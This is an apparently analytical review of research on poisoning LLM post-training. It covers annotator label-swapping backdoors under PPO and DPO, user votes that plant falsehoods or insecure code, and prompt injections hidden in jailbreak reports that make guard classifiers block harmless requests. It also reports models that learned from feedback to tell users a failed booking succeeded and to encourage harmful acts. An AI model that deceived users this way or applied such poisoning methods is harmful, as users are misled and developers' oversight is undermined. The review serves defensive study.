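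The average scores suggest that the assistants stayed harmless without the trigger, but some sample answers in the paper look less normal. At 10% poisoning, both sizes of model replied to several harmful prompts with only an ellipsis. A clean reward model may score these replies well because they are harmless, but a developer would notice that the assistant was not answering. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training process was brittle and sometimes produced poor text.

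### What the experiment assumes

Rando and Tramèr follow Anthropic's published set-up, in which nobody checks the labels and the annotators' prompts are reused for PPO. If a developer used other prompts for PPO, those prompts would not contain the trigger, so even a thoroughly corrupted reward model could not reward harmful answers to it.

Rando and Tramèr may also have underestimated the attack because they could only relabel data that other people had collected. The answers in the dataset came from Anthropic's models, not from the Llama 2 models under attack. A real annotator would see the target's own answers and could try prompts until one produced something harmful.

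They say a 5% share may be impractical. But Anthropic's busiest early workers each supplied about 4% of the data, so two of them together could have passed that threshold. The two workers would still have had to put the same odd word into about 2,100 prompts, and a developer could find it by counting unusual words.

### Direct preference optimization

Many developers have replaced PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It trains the assistant on the same comparisons and with the same loss, but replaces the reward model's score with

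$$\hat r(p,x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(x\mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid p)}$$

This measures how much more likely the assistant has become to write answer $x$ than it was before DPO started. A swapped label therefore directly raises the probability of the harmful answer in the dataset. DPO removes the obstacle the attacker faced under PPO, where the assistant first had to write that answer itself.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, ran the attack on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with the same harmlessness data. They concluded that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough, compared with about 4% for PPO. To get that result, they selected the comparisons on which a false label has the most effect. They trained a clean copy of the model with DPO, ranked all the comparisons by how strongly that copy favoured the correct answer, and swapped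 the labels at the top of the list.

GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the ratings for Llama 2 7B with the trigger. A rating of about 2 indicates almost no effect, since random poisoning of 0.1% produced ratings between 1.7 and 2.3.

| Passes through the data | 0.5%, random | 0.5%, selected | 4%, random | 4%, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
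| 2 | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 4.18 |
| 3 | 2.06 | 2.61 | 3.18 | 4.10 |
| 4 | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.48 | 4.23 |
| 5 | 2.26 | 3.42 | 3.43 | 4.24 |

After five training passes, selected examples making up 0.5% of the data did as much harm as random ones making up 4%. After two passes, the selected examples did almost no harm, so the result depends on a fairly long training run. A lower $\beta$ also made the models easier to poison, because it lets them move further from where they started.

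An annotator would struggle to use this method. It requires the whole dataset and a cleanly trained copy of the target, and an outsider has neither. A similar open model may be a poor substitute for that copy, because Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the most influential examples differ between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. The random columns are a better guide for an annotator who has to poison whatever conversations come up. In those columns, DPO needed 4% to 5% of the data to be poisoned, about the same as PPO.

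When Pathmanathan and colleagues swapped labels without adding a trigger, they had to corrupt about 25% of the data, even when they selected the examples carefully. Attacks without a trigger need more data because honest examples cover the same kinds of prompts as the false ones and counteract them.

### Model size, poison share and unseen triggers

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, mostly trained with DPO. It tested two attacks, both triggered by an ordinary short question.

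The first attack is meant to make the model mention a particular name, such as Tesla or Starbucks. Fu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the preferred answers in 3% of the data to include the name, which gives the attacker more power than a real annotator has. In the second attack, they added the trigger and swapped the labels in 5% of the data to make the model worse in one respect, such as helpfulness. This is much closer to what an annotator could do, although they again selected the examples, choosing pairs of similar overall quality so that the swap would be hard to spot.

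The effect of the name attack varied widely between models. Averaged over four names, the trigger raised the share of answers containing the name by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B and by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9B. Model size did not explain the difference. The effect rose from 31 points at 7B to 78 at 14B in the Qwen-2.5 family, but fell from 67 points at 7B to 12 at 13B in Llama 2.

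Some of this variation may reflect the trigger more than the models. Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla in only about 6% more of its answers when the trigger was the ordinary question. With a rare word or an out-of-place phrase as the trigger, the figure rose above 84%, and Qwen-1.5-14B was above 95% with the same triggers. A model that looks resistant may just have failed to learn a common phrase as a trigger. Real attackers can choose a more effective trigger, although odd ones are also easier for a developer to find.

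The label-swapping attack gave more regular results. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average damage over four qualities rose with every step in size, from 16 points at 0.5B to 33 points at 32B, but the larger models also started with higher scores. From 0.5B to 14B, the trigger removed 75% to 82% of the clean model's helpfulness score, with no steady trend. Larger models were therefore no more resistant to the attack, but they weren't clearly more fragile either. Honesty was much harder to damage than helpfulness and fell by no more than 12 points in any of the 22 models.

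Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%. They found that the logarithm of the frequency $f$ with which a model mentions the name rises in a straight line with the share $r$. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla,

$$\log f = 143.37\,r-7.41$$

Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency of the name in the model's answers by about four. This exponential growth starts from a tiny base, so small shares of poison have small effects. The formula from Fu and colleagues puts the name in about one answer in 400 at 1% poisoning, and about one in 22 at 3%. For this case, that suggests their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially doesn't hold. The result could differ with a stronger trigger, and researchers dispute whether the share of poison is the right quantity to measure at all.

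Fu and colleagues also showed that a backdoor can respond to triggers that were not in the training data. They added a "current year" to every prompt, using 2022 or 2023 for clean examples and 2024 or 2025 for the poisoned 3%. Llama-3-8B scored about 63 for helpfulness when the prompt gave a year up to 2023, and 27 when it gave 2024. It scored 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, though neither year appeared in training. The model had learned something like "after 2023" as the trigger. An annotator could not add dates to other people's prompts, but a developer who puts the date in every conversation would supply the trigger.

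Rewording an ordinary trigger weakened it a lot. The original question reduced Llama-3-8B's helpfulness by 48 points, while six paraphrases each reduced it by 2 to 19 points.

### Has the robustness held up?

It has held up well when the annotator can corrupt only the preference data and the developer uses PPO. The best evidence comes from *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* by Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026). They tested Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 on the same Anthropic data, poisoning each training stage separately and then in combination. They checked by hand whether the assistant complied with harmful requests it had not seen in training.

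When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 5% of the preference data but left the fine-tuning data clean, the attack's success rate stayed near zero under PPO. This is even more reassuring than the 2023 result. Rando and Tramèr, however, had written in a footnote that their attack also works when the fine-tuning data is clean. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 4,500 examples of refusals. An assistant that nearly always refuses produces hardly any harmful answers for a poisoned reward model to reward.

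The protection disappeared in the larger models when the attacker could also poison the fine-tuning data. When 2% of the refusal examples (90 in total) were poisoned, the fine-tuned models complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Fine-tuning can therefore plant a broad backdoor on its own, contrary to what Rando and Tramèr found. Their poisoned answers came from old crowdworker conversations, while Sanderson and colleagues used complete, compliant answers, which may implant the backdoor more effectively.

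Clean preference training then suppressed this backdoor almost entirely, but a poisoned reward model brought it back. In Llama 3 8B, the effect appeared only when the attacker had poisoned both stages. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, resisted the combined attack even when 10% of the preference data was poisoned.

Annotators would not normally write fine-tuning examples, but a developer can unintentionally let them influence that data by fine-tuning on the answers they marked as better, as Rando and Tramèr did. A single swapped label then corrupts both the fine-tuning data and the preference data. If the two datasets were kept separate, an attacker would need access to both. Two attackers who don't know about each other are less of a worry, because when Sanderson and colleagues gave each stage a different trigger, neither trigger had more than a negligible effect after PPO.

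DPO was far less robust in the same experiments. With clean fine-tuning data, Qwen3 1.7B complied with 93% of triggered requests when a random 1.5% of comparisons were poisoned, and with 100% when 2% were. Adding about 22 poisoned fine-tuning examples reduced the number of poisoned comparisons needed for full compliance from about 850 to about 425.

Poisoning has worked less well in other DPO experiments. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted Fu and colleagues' method and poisoned 10% of the comparisons. The attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model, even though both had learned to favour the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs. DPO teaches a model to rank one given answer above another, but the model may still write something else when answering a new prompt. The share of comparisons an attacker needs to poison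 evidently depends on details of the training run, so it would be unwise to rely on any single threshold.

In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) repeated Rando and Tramèr's attack with 1% poisoning, but they also poisoned the fine-tuning data and attached the trigger only to violent requests. Their 1% amounts to about 425 examples, or 5% of the violent requests in the dataset. They reported success rates of about 62% under PPO, on Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and 71% under DPO, on Llama 3.1 8B. Because the setup differed, the PPO result does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding about PPO.

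Dutta and colleagues' models also seem to have been fairly unsafe to begin with. When violent requests came with angry remarks instead of the trained trigger, the two poisoned PPO models still gave harmful answers 42% and 44% of the time. The trigger therefore seems to have added only about 20 percentage points to that rate.

The study focused mainly on the angry remarks. Dutta and colleagues wanted a backdoor that responds to a mood, so that an angry user with violent intentions would trigger it without knowing it existed. They poisoned the data with 100 varied expressions of anger, again at 1%. Because this trigger is spread over many natural sentences, a developer can't find it by counting odd words. When tested with expressions it had not seen, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 72% of requests, compared with 48% when it had been trained with a single rare word.

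Some newer training methods score answers with fixed rules, for example by checking the result of a calculation, instead of using preference labels. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this leaves a dishonest annotator with no label to swap. An attacker who can tamper with the training tasks can still attack such training. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) found that a small number of poisoned examples in the tasks could plant a jailbreak backdoor.

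None of these PPO experiments used a model larger than the 13B version of Llama 2 from 2023, and all of them relied on Anthropic's 2022 data. Because of this shared data, the agreement between Rando and Tramèr's results and those of Sanderson and colleagues is weaker support than agreement across two independent datasets would be. The experiments also don't show how a much larger assistant would respond to an annotator who could see its answers and adapt to them.

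## Experiments with ordinary users' ratings

An ordinary user who wants to spread a falsehood has a harder task than a dishonest annotator. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the annotator planted a secret word in harmful prompts and needed the model to misbehave only when that word appeared, whereas the user has to change the model's answers to other people's questions, which contain no trigger word. The main evidence that users' votes can do this comes from *LLM Hypnosis*, which Hilel and colleagues published in July 2025 and revised in 2026.

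### Getting the model to write the falsehood

The attacker in this study can only send prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. To get the model to write something false, the attacker asks it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the response if it is false and downvotes it if it is true. If the developer trains on these votes, the model may start giving the false statement to people who simply ask about the subject.

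Hilel and colleagues set three conditions for a useful vote:

- The attacker's prompt should resemble the question that strangers will ask, so that what the model learns from one carries over to the other.
- The prompt should make the model give the false answer fairly often, or the attacker will have nothing to upvote.
- The model should not be certain to give the false answer, because then a vote teaches it very little.

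The experiments covered two versions of the attack. In one, the prompt contains only the random choice. In the other, the attacker adds the ordinary question at the end to make the prompt more like what a stranger would type.

### What a single vote changes

Hilel and colleagues mostly trained their models with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed this method for data that records only whether someone liked or disliked an answer. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a vote $f$ (+1 for a like, −1 for a dislike), training lowers

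$$1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r(x,y)-z_0\,]\big),\qquad r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began, and $z_0$ measures how far the model has drifted overall. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the effect of an example levels off. Training pushes $r$ above $z_0$ for liked answers and below it for disliked ones. Because $z_0$ rises as the model drifts, the model can't do well by making every training answer more likely, and has to learn what distinguishes the liked ones.

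Suppose the attacker's prompt draws the false answer with probability $p$ and the true one otherwise. Early in training, a like for the false answer pushes the model towards it with a strength proportional to $1-p$. A model that already gives the answer 99% of the time has almost no room to become more certain, so the push is 50 times weaker than at 50%. A like for a rare answer has a strong effect, but the attacker seldom gets to cast it. Dislikes for the true answer help as well, with a strength proportional to $p$. Counting both kinds of vote, the average push per attempt is proportional to

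$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p)$$

This is highest when $p$ is 50% and about 25 times lower when $p$ is 1% or 99%, so the attacker asks for a random choice.

DPO, the method that proved easy for annotators to poison, needs two answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and another $y_l$. With $r$ defined as above, the loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

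Lowering the loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. An attacker can use a pair only if one answer is true and the other false. Two answers drawn from the attacker's prompt form such a pair with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the attacker again does best when true and false answers are equally likely.

### Multiple-choice results

Hilel and colleagues attacked Zephyr-7B-beta, an open-weight chat model with 7 billion parameters. In the basic experiment they trained it on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned and 1,800 from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that stood in for honest users. No real users took part. Scripts assembled the poisoned records from prepared statements and assigned the votes by rule. This is a fair substitute for real users if the model copies one of the two statements word for word, as the attacker prompts it to.

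One false claim was that a "wag" is an animal living in the African jungle. To test whether the model had learned it, Hilel and colleagues checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to a true statement or a false one. They used the same test for fake financial news and for code that turns off the check of a website's security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the connection.

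| False content | Training data | Chose the false option without poisoning | Chose it after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, random choice only | 200 poisoned, 1,800 ordinary | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animal, with the question added | 200 poisoned, 1,800 ordinary | 5% | 65% |
| Fake financial news | 1,000 poisoned, 2,000 ordinary | 27% | 85% |
| Fake financial news | 1,000 poisoned, 10,000 ordinary | 32% | 73% |
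| Insecure code | 2,000 poisoned, 3,000 ordinary | 0–3% | 53% |

Adding the question raised the result for the invented animal by 14 points, as expected from the condition about resemblance. The model's score on TinyMMLU, a shortened general-knowledge test, stayed at around 60% throughout, so a developer who relied on such a test would not have noticed the attack.

The fake-news results overstate the attack's effect, because the model preferred the false headline about 34% of the time even with no poisoned examples. Hilel and colleagues attribute this to a small model's tendency to make things up. Poisoning raised the rate by 58 percentage points with 2,000 ordinary examples and by 41 with 10,000. Hilel and colleagues trained 240 models for each combination of poisoned and ordinary data, so these figures don't depend on a single training run.

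A multiple-choice test can also overstate what a model has learned. Suppose training makes a false sentence a thousand times more likely, from one in a billion to one in a million, while the true sentence stays at one in two million. The model would pass the test by choosing the false sentence, although it would almost never write either one. Hilel and colleagues also derived the false options from statements they had used in training, so a model could pass because training had made those particular sentences more likely.

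The learning rate, which controls how far each batch of examples moves the model, may also have helped the attack. Hilel and colleagues used 0.0001, which is 20 times the 0.000005 that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. Hilel and colleagues call their rate common for LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found that their lower default worked best with LoRA too. The same votes might have a smaller effect on a model trained at a lower rate.

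### Open-ended answers

Open-ended answers matter more than multiple-choice scores because chatbot users ask questions and read the answers. In tests with open-ended questions, the poisoned model wrote insecure code in 60% of its answers but repeated false facts in only 16%, even when half of 10,000 training examples were poisoned. Hilel and colleagues give still lower figures on a poster for a 2026 workshop, with 11% for the invented animal and 8% for the fake news.

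GPT-4o judged these answers. It scored each one from 0 to 1 for explicit repetition of a planted claim ($E$) and for subtler signs of influence ($S$), and an answer counted as poisoned if

$$0.7E+0.3S\ge 0.4$$

An answer that only hinted at the false claim could score at most 0.3, so the 16% includes only answers that repeated at least part of the claim. For code, Hilel and colleagues checked directly whether the security setting was off.

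The models for this test risked collapsing under KTO at the original learning rate, so the researchers cut the rate to a fifth and trained on the data three times instead of once. The multiple-choice and open-ended figures therefore come from different models, and the gap between 65% and 16% doesn't measure how often a single model has learned a falsehood but doesn't state it.

The attack worked much better on code than on facts, probably because Zephyr could already write the insecure line, a short and common setting, and the votes only had to make it more frequent. To repeat a false fact, the model has to produce a claim it would otherwise hardly ever make. However, Hilel and colleagues tested only one kind of insecure code. The difference makes code the more worrying target, especially since a programmer who copies an insecure line may never look at it again, while someone who reads that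 the S&P 500 fell 9% in a day can easily check.

### Results with DPO, and the wording of the abstract

The first version of the paper tested only KTO. For the revision, Hilel and colleagues repeated the baseline experiments with DPO on the same model and data and found a much smaller effect. They report figures of 11% and 5%, yet describe the two methods as comparable.

This is surprising because DPO was the easier method to poison in the experiments with annotators. The loss functions don't explain it, since one DPO pair drawn at even odds initially pushes the model harder than one KTO vote. The reason is probably that what the model learned didn't carry over to other prompts. An annotator's trigger takes the same form in training and in later use, whereas the user's votes all concern an odd prompt and have to affect the answer to a plain question. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor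 Attacks* supports this explanation, because its DPO models had learned to rank the attacker's answers first but often didn't write them.

In the 2026 abstract, Hilel and colleagues write that a single user can cause "persistent, system-wide changes", that the effects persist under both KTO and DPO, and that preference training can make "durable knowledge-level updates". Parts of these claims go beyond their results.

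The effect is system-wide because everyone who uses the retrained model gets the same weights. A single user could cause it, depending on the size of the dataset. At 20 seconds a vote, 200 votes would take a little over an hour and 5,000 would take about 28 hours. But those votes made up 10% and 50% of the training data, and no single user of a popular chatbot supplies close to 10% of its feedback.

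"Durable" is harder to defend because the experiments end with a test of the newly trained model. A company would go on to train it on other data, which might or might not erase the false claim. The DPO results also don't support the abstract's conclusion that the weakness is "not loss-specific"; they suggest that the choice of method matters a great deal. "Knowledge-level" describes the multiple-choice results much better than the open-ended ones, where at most 16% of answers counted as poisoned.

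### Can honest users outvote an attacker?

Hilel and colleagues list three reasons why people have thought it safe to train on users' votes. One is that many honest users should outvote a few dishonest ones.

Their fake-news experiment tests this directly. With 1,000 poisoned examples, raising the number of ordinary ones from 2,000 to 10,000 cut the poisoned share from 33% to 9%, but the attack still kept about 70% of its effect. Honest data did weaken the attack, just far less than in proportion. (On their poster, Hilel and colleagues credit ordinary data with helping the poisoned behaviour to generalise. The fall from 85% to 73% doesn't support that.)

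Honest votes offer limited protection against poisoned ones because most of them concern other prompts or answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that when people disagree over the same two answers to the same prompt, KTO's update favours the majority's answer as long as likes and dislikes have equal weight. DPO can end up favouring the minority's answer, but only if the model was already much more likely to give it before training. With a 60–40 split and $\beta=0.1$, the minority's answer would have to start out about 58 times as likely as the majority's.

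An attacker should therefore lose a contest over a popular question under either method. But nobody else votes on wags, and honest users don't send prompts that ask for a random choice between a truth and a falsehood. An attacker who picks an obscure subject may face no opposing votes.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a model can learn harmful behaviour from user ratings without any attacker. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on likes and dislikes from simulated users played by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as go back to taking drugs, and some of them rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions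 and encouraged only them. The other users' ratings didn't prevent this, because they taught the model how to treat users like those who gave them.

This model passed tests more closely related to its fault than the general-knowledge test that Hilel and colleagues' poisoned model passed. When 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, it scored the same as the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Those benchmarks didn't include the kind of user who triggered the behaviour.

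This result also limits an attacker. The model behaved badly only with the users who had rewarded that behaviour, which is of little use to someone who wants to mislead strangers. To reach strangers, the attacker has to vote in conversations that look like theirs, and on a common subject honest users vote in those conversations too.

Hilel and colleagues' experiments may also understate how well dilution works in practice. For the ordinary data, they chose UltraFeedback, which Zephyr had already trained on, so that it would barely change the model. Real feedback would change the model more, and some of it might counteract the poison. Their largest set of honest examples, 10,000, is also tiny compared with the feedback a popular chatbot receives. A few hundred poisoned votes might still be enough among millions if their number matters more than their share, but these experiments are too small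 to show which matters more.

### Are the effects of votes only shallow?

Likes can add new factual content to a model, at least well enough for it to recognise the content later. Hilel and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker full control and letting them write the liked answers directly. With 10% of 2,000 examples poisoned, the model chose the false statements about invented animals 97% of the time. This result weakens a second reason for confidence, the view that preference training changes a model's tone, style and readiness to refuse but not what it knows.

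The open-ended results are a good argument for the other side. If a model picks out a false statement in a test but seldom repeats it, the change is fairly shallow from a user's point of view. More poisoned data or different training might close that gap, but the attack already made up half the training data in the experiment that reached 16%.

Ratings can change a model's behaviour, though, as the insecure code shows. Williams and colleagues got still more drastic changes from a safety-trained model. When all the simulated users gave exploitable feedback, the model began encouraging violence and theft after only a few rounds of KTO. In another setting, a booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the error. The model learned to tell them that their booking had succeeded, because users who heard about the error tended to give it a thumbs-down. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters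 also became much more harmful, so the effect isn't confined to one small model.

These are serious changes in conduct, not just in tone or style. But they came from feedback in which every user shared the same weakness, and a saboteur would have to produce that pattern alone.

### Does it help that users can't write the answers?

The third reason is that users can only rate what the model has written. This restricts the attacker. The false statements were chosen 97% of the time when the attacker wrote the answers, but 65% or 51% of the time when the model wrote them. But a user who can choose the prompt has a lot of influence over the answer.

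Hilel and colleagues report on their poster that, when given the attacker's prompt, Zephyr gave the false answer 68% of the time, Qwen 2.5 47% and GPT-5 43%. These rates are all close enough to 50% to make the votes useful. By the formula above, the average push per attempt would be at least 87% of its maximum.

An attacker might not even need to rate answers. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, studied users who supply only prompts, while a reward model scores the answers. One version of the attack selects prompts that draw toxic answers to which the reward model mistakenly gives high scores, and the other adds text to the start of the prompt to steer the answer. Poisoning 1% of the prompts as much as doubled the model's toxicity score when a chosen trigger word appeared. Chen and colleagues call a hidden compromise of this kind "potentially inevitable"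 wherever developers train on users' prompts. That is a strong conclusion to draw from this result, because a low toxicity score can double and still be low.

Users' lack of control over the responses they rate also limits some attackers more than others. A model will copy out a harmless-looking sentence about an invented animal, but a safety-trained model may refuse to write instructions for a weapon, leaving the attacker nothing to upvote. Users' votes are therefore better suited to spreading falsehoods and bad habits than to planting the kind of jailbreak that a dishonest annotator could attempt.

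### Later work and commercial systems

Later researchers have mostly studied attackers with other kinds of access. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses mathematically how DPO behaves when an attacker can flip labels in a finished dataset. Ordinary users can't do that, because they add new records and never see anyone else's.

*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) examines feedback that changes an assistant without retraining it. Some developers have a language model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrite the assistant's instructions, keeping the versions that score well. In one experiment, all the queries came from bad actors and the score was supposed to measure only helpfulness. The optimizer still began by rewriting the instructions so that the assistant would refuse harmful requests, because the score happened to reward safety as well. With a stricter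 measure of helpfulness, attacks succeeded much more often.

None of these experiments retrained a commercial assistant on dishonest votes. At 43%, GPT-5 writes the false answer often enough for the first step of the attack to work on a commercial model. That result doesn't show whether OpenAI would train on the votes or what the next model would learn from them. The sycophantic GPT-4o update doesn't show this either, because the votes behind it were sincere.

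Outsiders can't easily fill this gap, because they would have to send false votes to a live product and wait for the next version, and a successful attack would mislead the public. A company could run the experiment privately on a copy of its own model, with its real filters and mix of feedback. Hilel and colleagues told the major providers about the attack and acknowledge that undisclosed filtering may already stop it.

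## Experiments with poisoned attack reports

Someone who reports a jailbreak controls only the wording of the report, so they have less influence over training than an annotator or a user who votes. The wording can still corrupt a guard classifier if it manipulates the language model that writes the variants.

### From one jailbreak to a retrained filter

When Peng and colleagues proposed rapid response in November 2024, attackers had been breaking new defences within hours of their release. Peng and colleagues accepted that some jailbreaks would succeed and concentrated on repairing the filter quickly afterwards. Their best method has four steps:

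1. The developer notices a jailbreak. This happens after the assistant has answered, through a check that is too slow to run while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen.
2. A language model reads the jailbreak, summarises its strategy, and writes a new jailbreak that applies the same strategy to a different harmful request. It does this up to 1,000 times per strategy.
3. The developer retrains the guard classifier on the reported jailbreaks and their variants, all labelled unsafe, and on an equal number of harmless queries. The harmless ones come from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.
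4. The developer resets the classifier's threshold so that the system refuses the same share of harmless queries as it did before.

Peng and colleagues tested this on six jailbreak strategies, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter in front of three assistants. They also altered each strategy to imitate attackers who adapt to a repaired filter. For example, they replaced a Caesar cipher with Morse code for writing requests. After the filter was trained on variants of one example per strategy, the attacks' success rate fell more than 240-fold for the known strategies and more than 15-fold for the altered ones. Refusals of ordinary queries rose only slightly.

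The variants accounted for much of the drop in attack success. When the researchers repeated the reported jailbreaks instead of writing variants, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% when they used 1,000 variants per strategy. The choice of model to write the variants mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest reduced attack success by about 40%.

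Some of the variants were faulty even though no attacker had tampered with them. Peng and colleagues show one that was supposed to be a request for a bomb but was instead a request for help building an emergency warning device for a neighbourhood. They don't describe removing such failures, so the filter may have learned to treat a few innocent requests as attacks. A saboteur would try to cause this error far more often and to choose which innocent requests it affects.

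They also saw an early sign that instructions hidden in a jailbreak could be a problem. Some of their jailbreaks contained text saying the content was safe, which got them past Llama Guard 2 because that filter is itself a language model and tends to follow instructions. They warned that attackers who knew about rapid response might find ways to exploit it, and called for research on this risk.

### Hidden instructions in a reported jailbreak

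Huang and colleagues presented that research at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. When the prompt injection in a report works, the model that should write variants of the jailbreak instead writes harmless queries of a kind the attacker has chosen, such as questions about law. These queries then enter training with the label "unsafe".

The injection is designed to take effect only while a model is writing variants, so a judge model that checks the report should classify it as a normal jailbreak, as it did in the experiments. The judge rated 97% of the poisoned reports as harmful, compared with 90% of the honest ones, and found that 88% of the poisoned reports and 89% of the honest ones pursued their original goal. A developer who kept only the reports that passed would lose about as many honest ones as poisoned ones.

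This check was easier to pass than some real ones, because the judge only read the text, whereas Google's staff reproduce the attack. The judge could therefore have accepted a jailbreak that no longer worked because of the added text.

Huang and colleagues used Llama Guard 4, a newer 12-billion-parameter version, as the classifier. They used Gemini models to write the variants because GPT and Claude refused the task.

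The filter fails in much the same way as the reward model that Rando and Tramèr corrupted, whose honest training examples never contained the attacker's trigger. Suppose the developer's 3,000 harmless queries include three multiple-choice questions, and the attacker adds 60 others, all labelled "unsafe". About 95% of the multiple-choice questions in the training set are then labelled unsafe, and the filter can reduce its training errors by blocking the format. A filter that does this has learned what researchers call a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with danger.

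### How many reports it takes

The training set in these experiments had 6,000 examples. Huang and colleagues started with 900 reported jailbreaks, 300 for each of three strategies. The Gemini models turned these into 3,000 variants, and the other 3,000 examples were harmless WildChat queries. Each report therefore produced 3.33 variants on average. If $r$ reports are poisoned, their share of the training set is

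$$p=\frac{3.33\,r}{6000}$$

Setting $r=18$ gives 60 poisoned examples, a poisoning rate of 1%. Those 18 reports make up 2% of all reports and 6% of the reports for the attacker's strategy. The true poisoning rate is somewhat lower than 1% because the injection sometimes fails and the model writes a real variant.

One report can have much more influence in the original method. When Peng and colleagues had a single example of a strategy, they generated all 1,000 of that strategy's variants from it, about 8% of a training set of about 12,000. With 25 examples, each would seed about 40 variants, or 0.3% of the set. The first person to report a new kind of jailbreak therefore has far more influence than people who report it later, and rapid response is meant for the period when few examples exist.

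Huang and colleagues write in their impact statement that a single input expands into "hundreds of poisoned training examples". That fits the setting of Peng and colleagues, but in Huang and colleagues' own experiments one report became three or four examples. Nobody has tested whether one dishonest report can do as much damage as 18. A single report might also be easier to notice. If every variant of a new jailbreak turned into a harmless question, the filter would have almost nothing to learn the new strategy from, and the developer would find that the repair hadn't worked. In the experiment with 18 poisoned reports, the filter could still learn the strategy from 282 honest reports.

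### Which harmless requests the filter blocked

Huang and colleagues tried to make the filter block harmless requests, both of one narrow kind and in general. In most of these attempts, they poisoned 1% of the training data.

Requests in a chosen format were the easiest to block. The researchers rewrote questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, in five formats and poisoned a separate filter to block each format. HTML is the format of web pages, and programs use JSON and YAML to store and exchange data. The table shows the percentage of harmless questions that each poisoned filter blocked. Without poisoning, the filters blocked almost none.

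| Format attacked | MMLU questions in that format | GPQA questions in that format | Highest rate for MMLU questions in another format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90.5 | 85.3 | 2.0 |
| Multiple choice | 100 | 100 | 23.2 |
| JSON | 100 | 98.2 | 7.7 |
| HTML | 100 | 100 | 0.3 |
| YAML | 100 | 100 | 0.3 |

The poisoned examples came from MMLU, so the results on GPQA's science questions are good evidence that the filters had learned the format rather than the particular questions. Software that calls an AI model often sends every request in one fixed format. If that format is JSON, a filter that blocked all JSON could shut the product down completely, while people typing into a chat window would notice no change.

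Subjects were harder to isolate. When Huang and colleagues targeted five subjects from MMLU one at a time, the filter blocked 98% of questions on professional law, 96% on econometrics, 75% on international law, 73% on machine learning and 47% on high-school biology. The average was 77.8%, compared with 4.7% for untargeted subjects. The attack on econometrics also caused the filter to block questions in related subjects such as machine learning.

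These subject results are weaker evidence about real users than the format results, because the law questions in the test came from the same exam collection as the poisoned ones. Exam questions on law have a recognisable style, with a short story about a plaintiff or a contract followed by possible answers. The researchers removed the multiple-choice layout, but the filter may still have learned the style as well as the subject. The experiment doesn't show whether the filter would have blocked a legal question written in a different style, such as a tenant asking whether a landlord can keep a deposit.

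An attack on programming work was even more selective. The poisoned filter blocked every task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but none of the general WildChat queries.

### Company names and general queries

Huang and colleagues also tried to block questions that mention one AI product and leave questions about its rivals alone. Their paper gives several sets of figures for this:

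| Version of the attack | Questions about the target blocked | Questions about rival products blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Main chart, target ChatGPT | 95% | Under 12% |
| Main text, target ChatGPT | 98% | 19% (Claude) |
| Smaller training batches, target Claude | 97% | 30–43% |
| Smaller training batches, target Gemini | 98% | 47–56% |
| Less carefully chosen poison, target ChatGPT | 98% | 70% (Claude) |
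| No hidden instructions, three targets | 6–9.5% | Not given |

Every version of the attack with hidden instructions blocked at least 95% of the questions about the target, but spillover onto rivals ranged from under 12% to 70%. Spillover depended partly on the size of the training batches, which the developer chooses and the attacker probably doesn't know. It was also lower when the poisoned queries came from WildChat, as the developer's harmless examples did, because the product's name was then the main difference between the two groups. A real attacker would seldom have access to the developer's harmless data.

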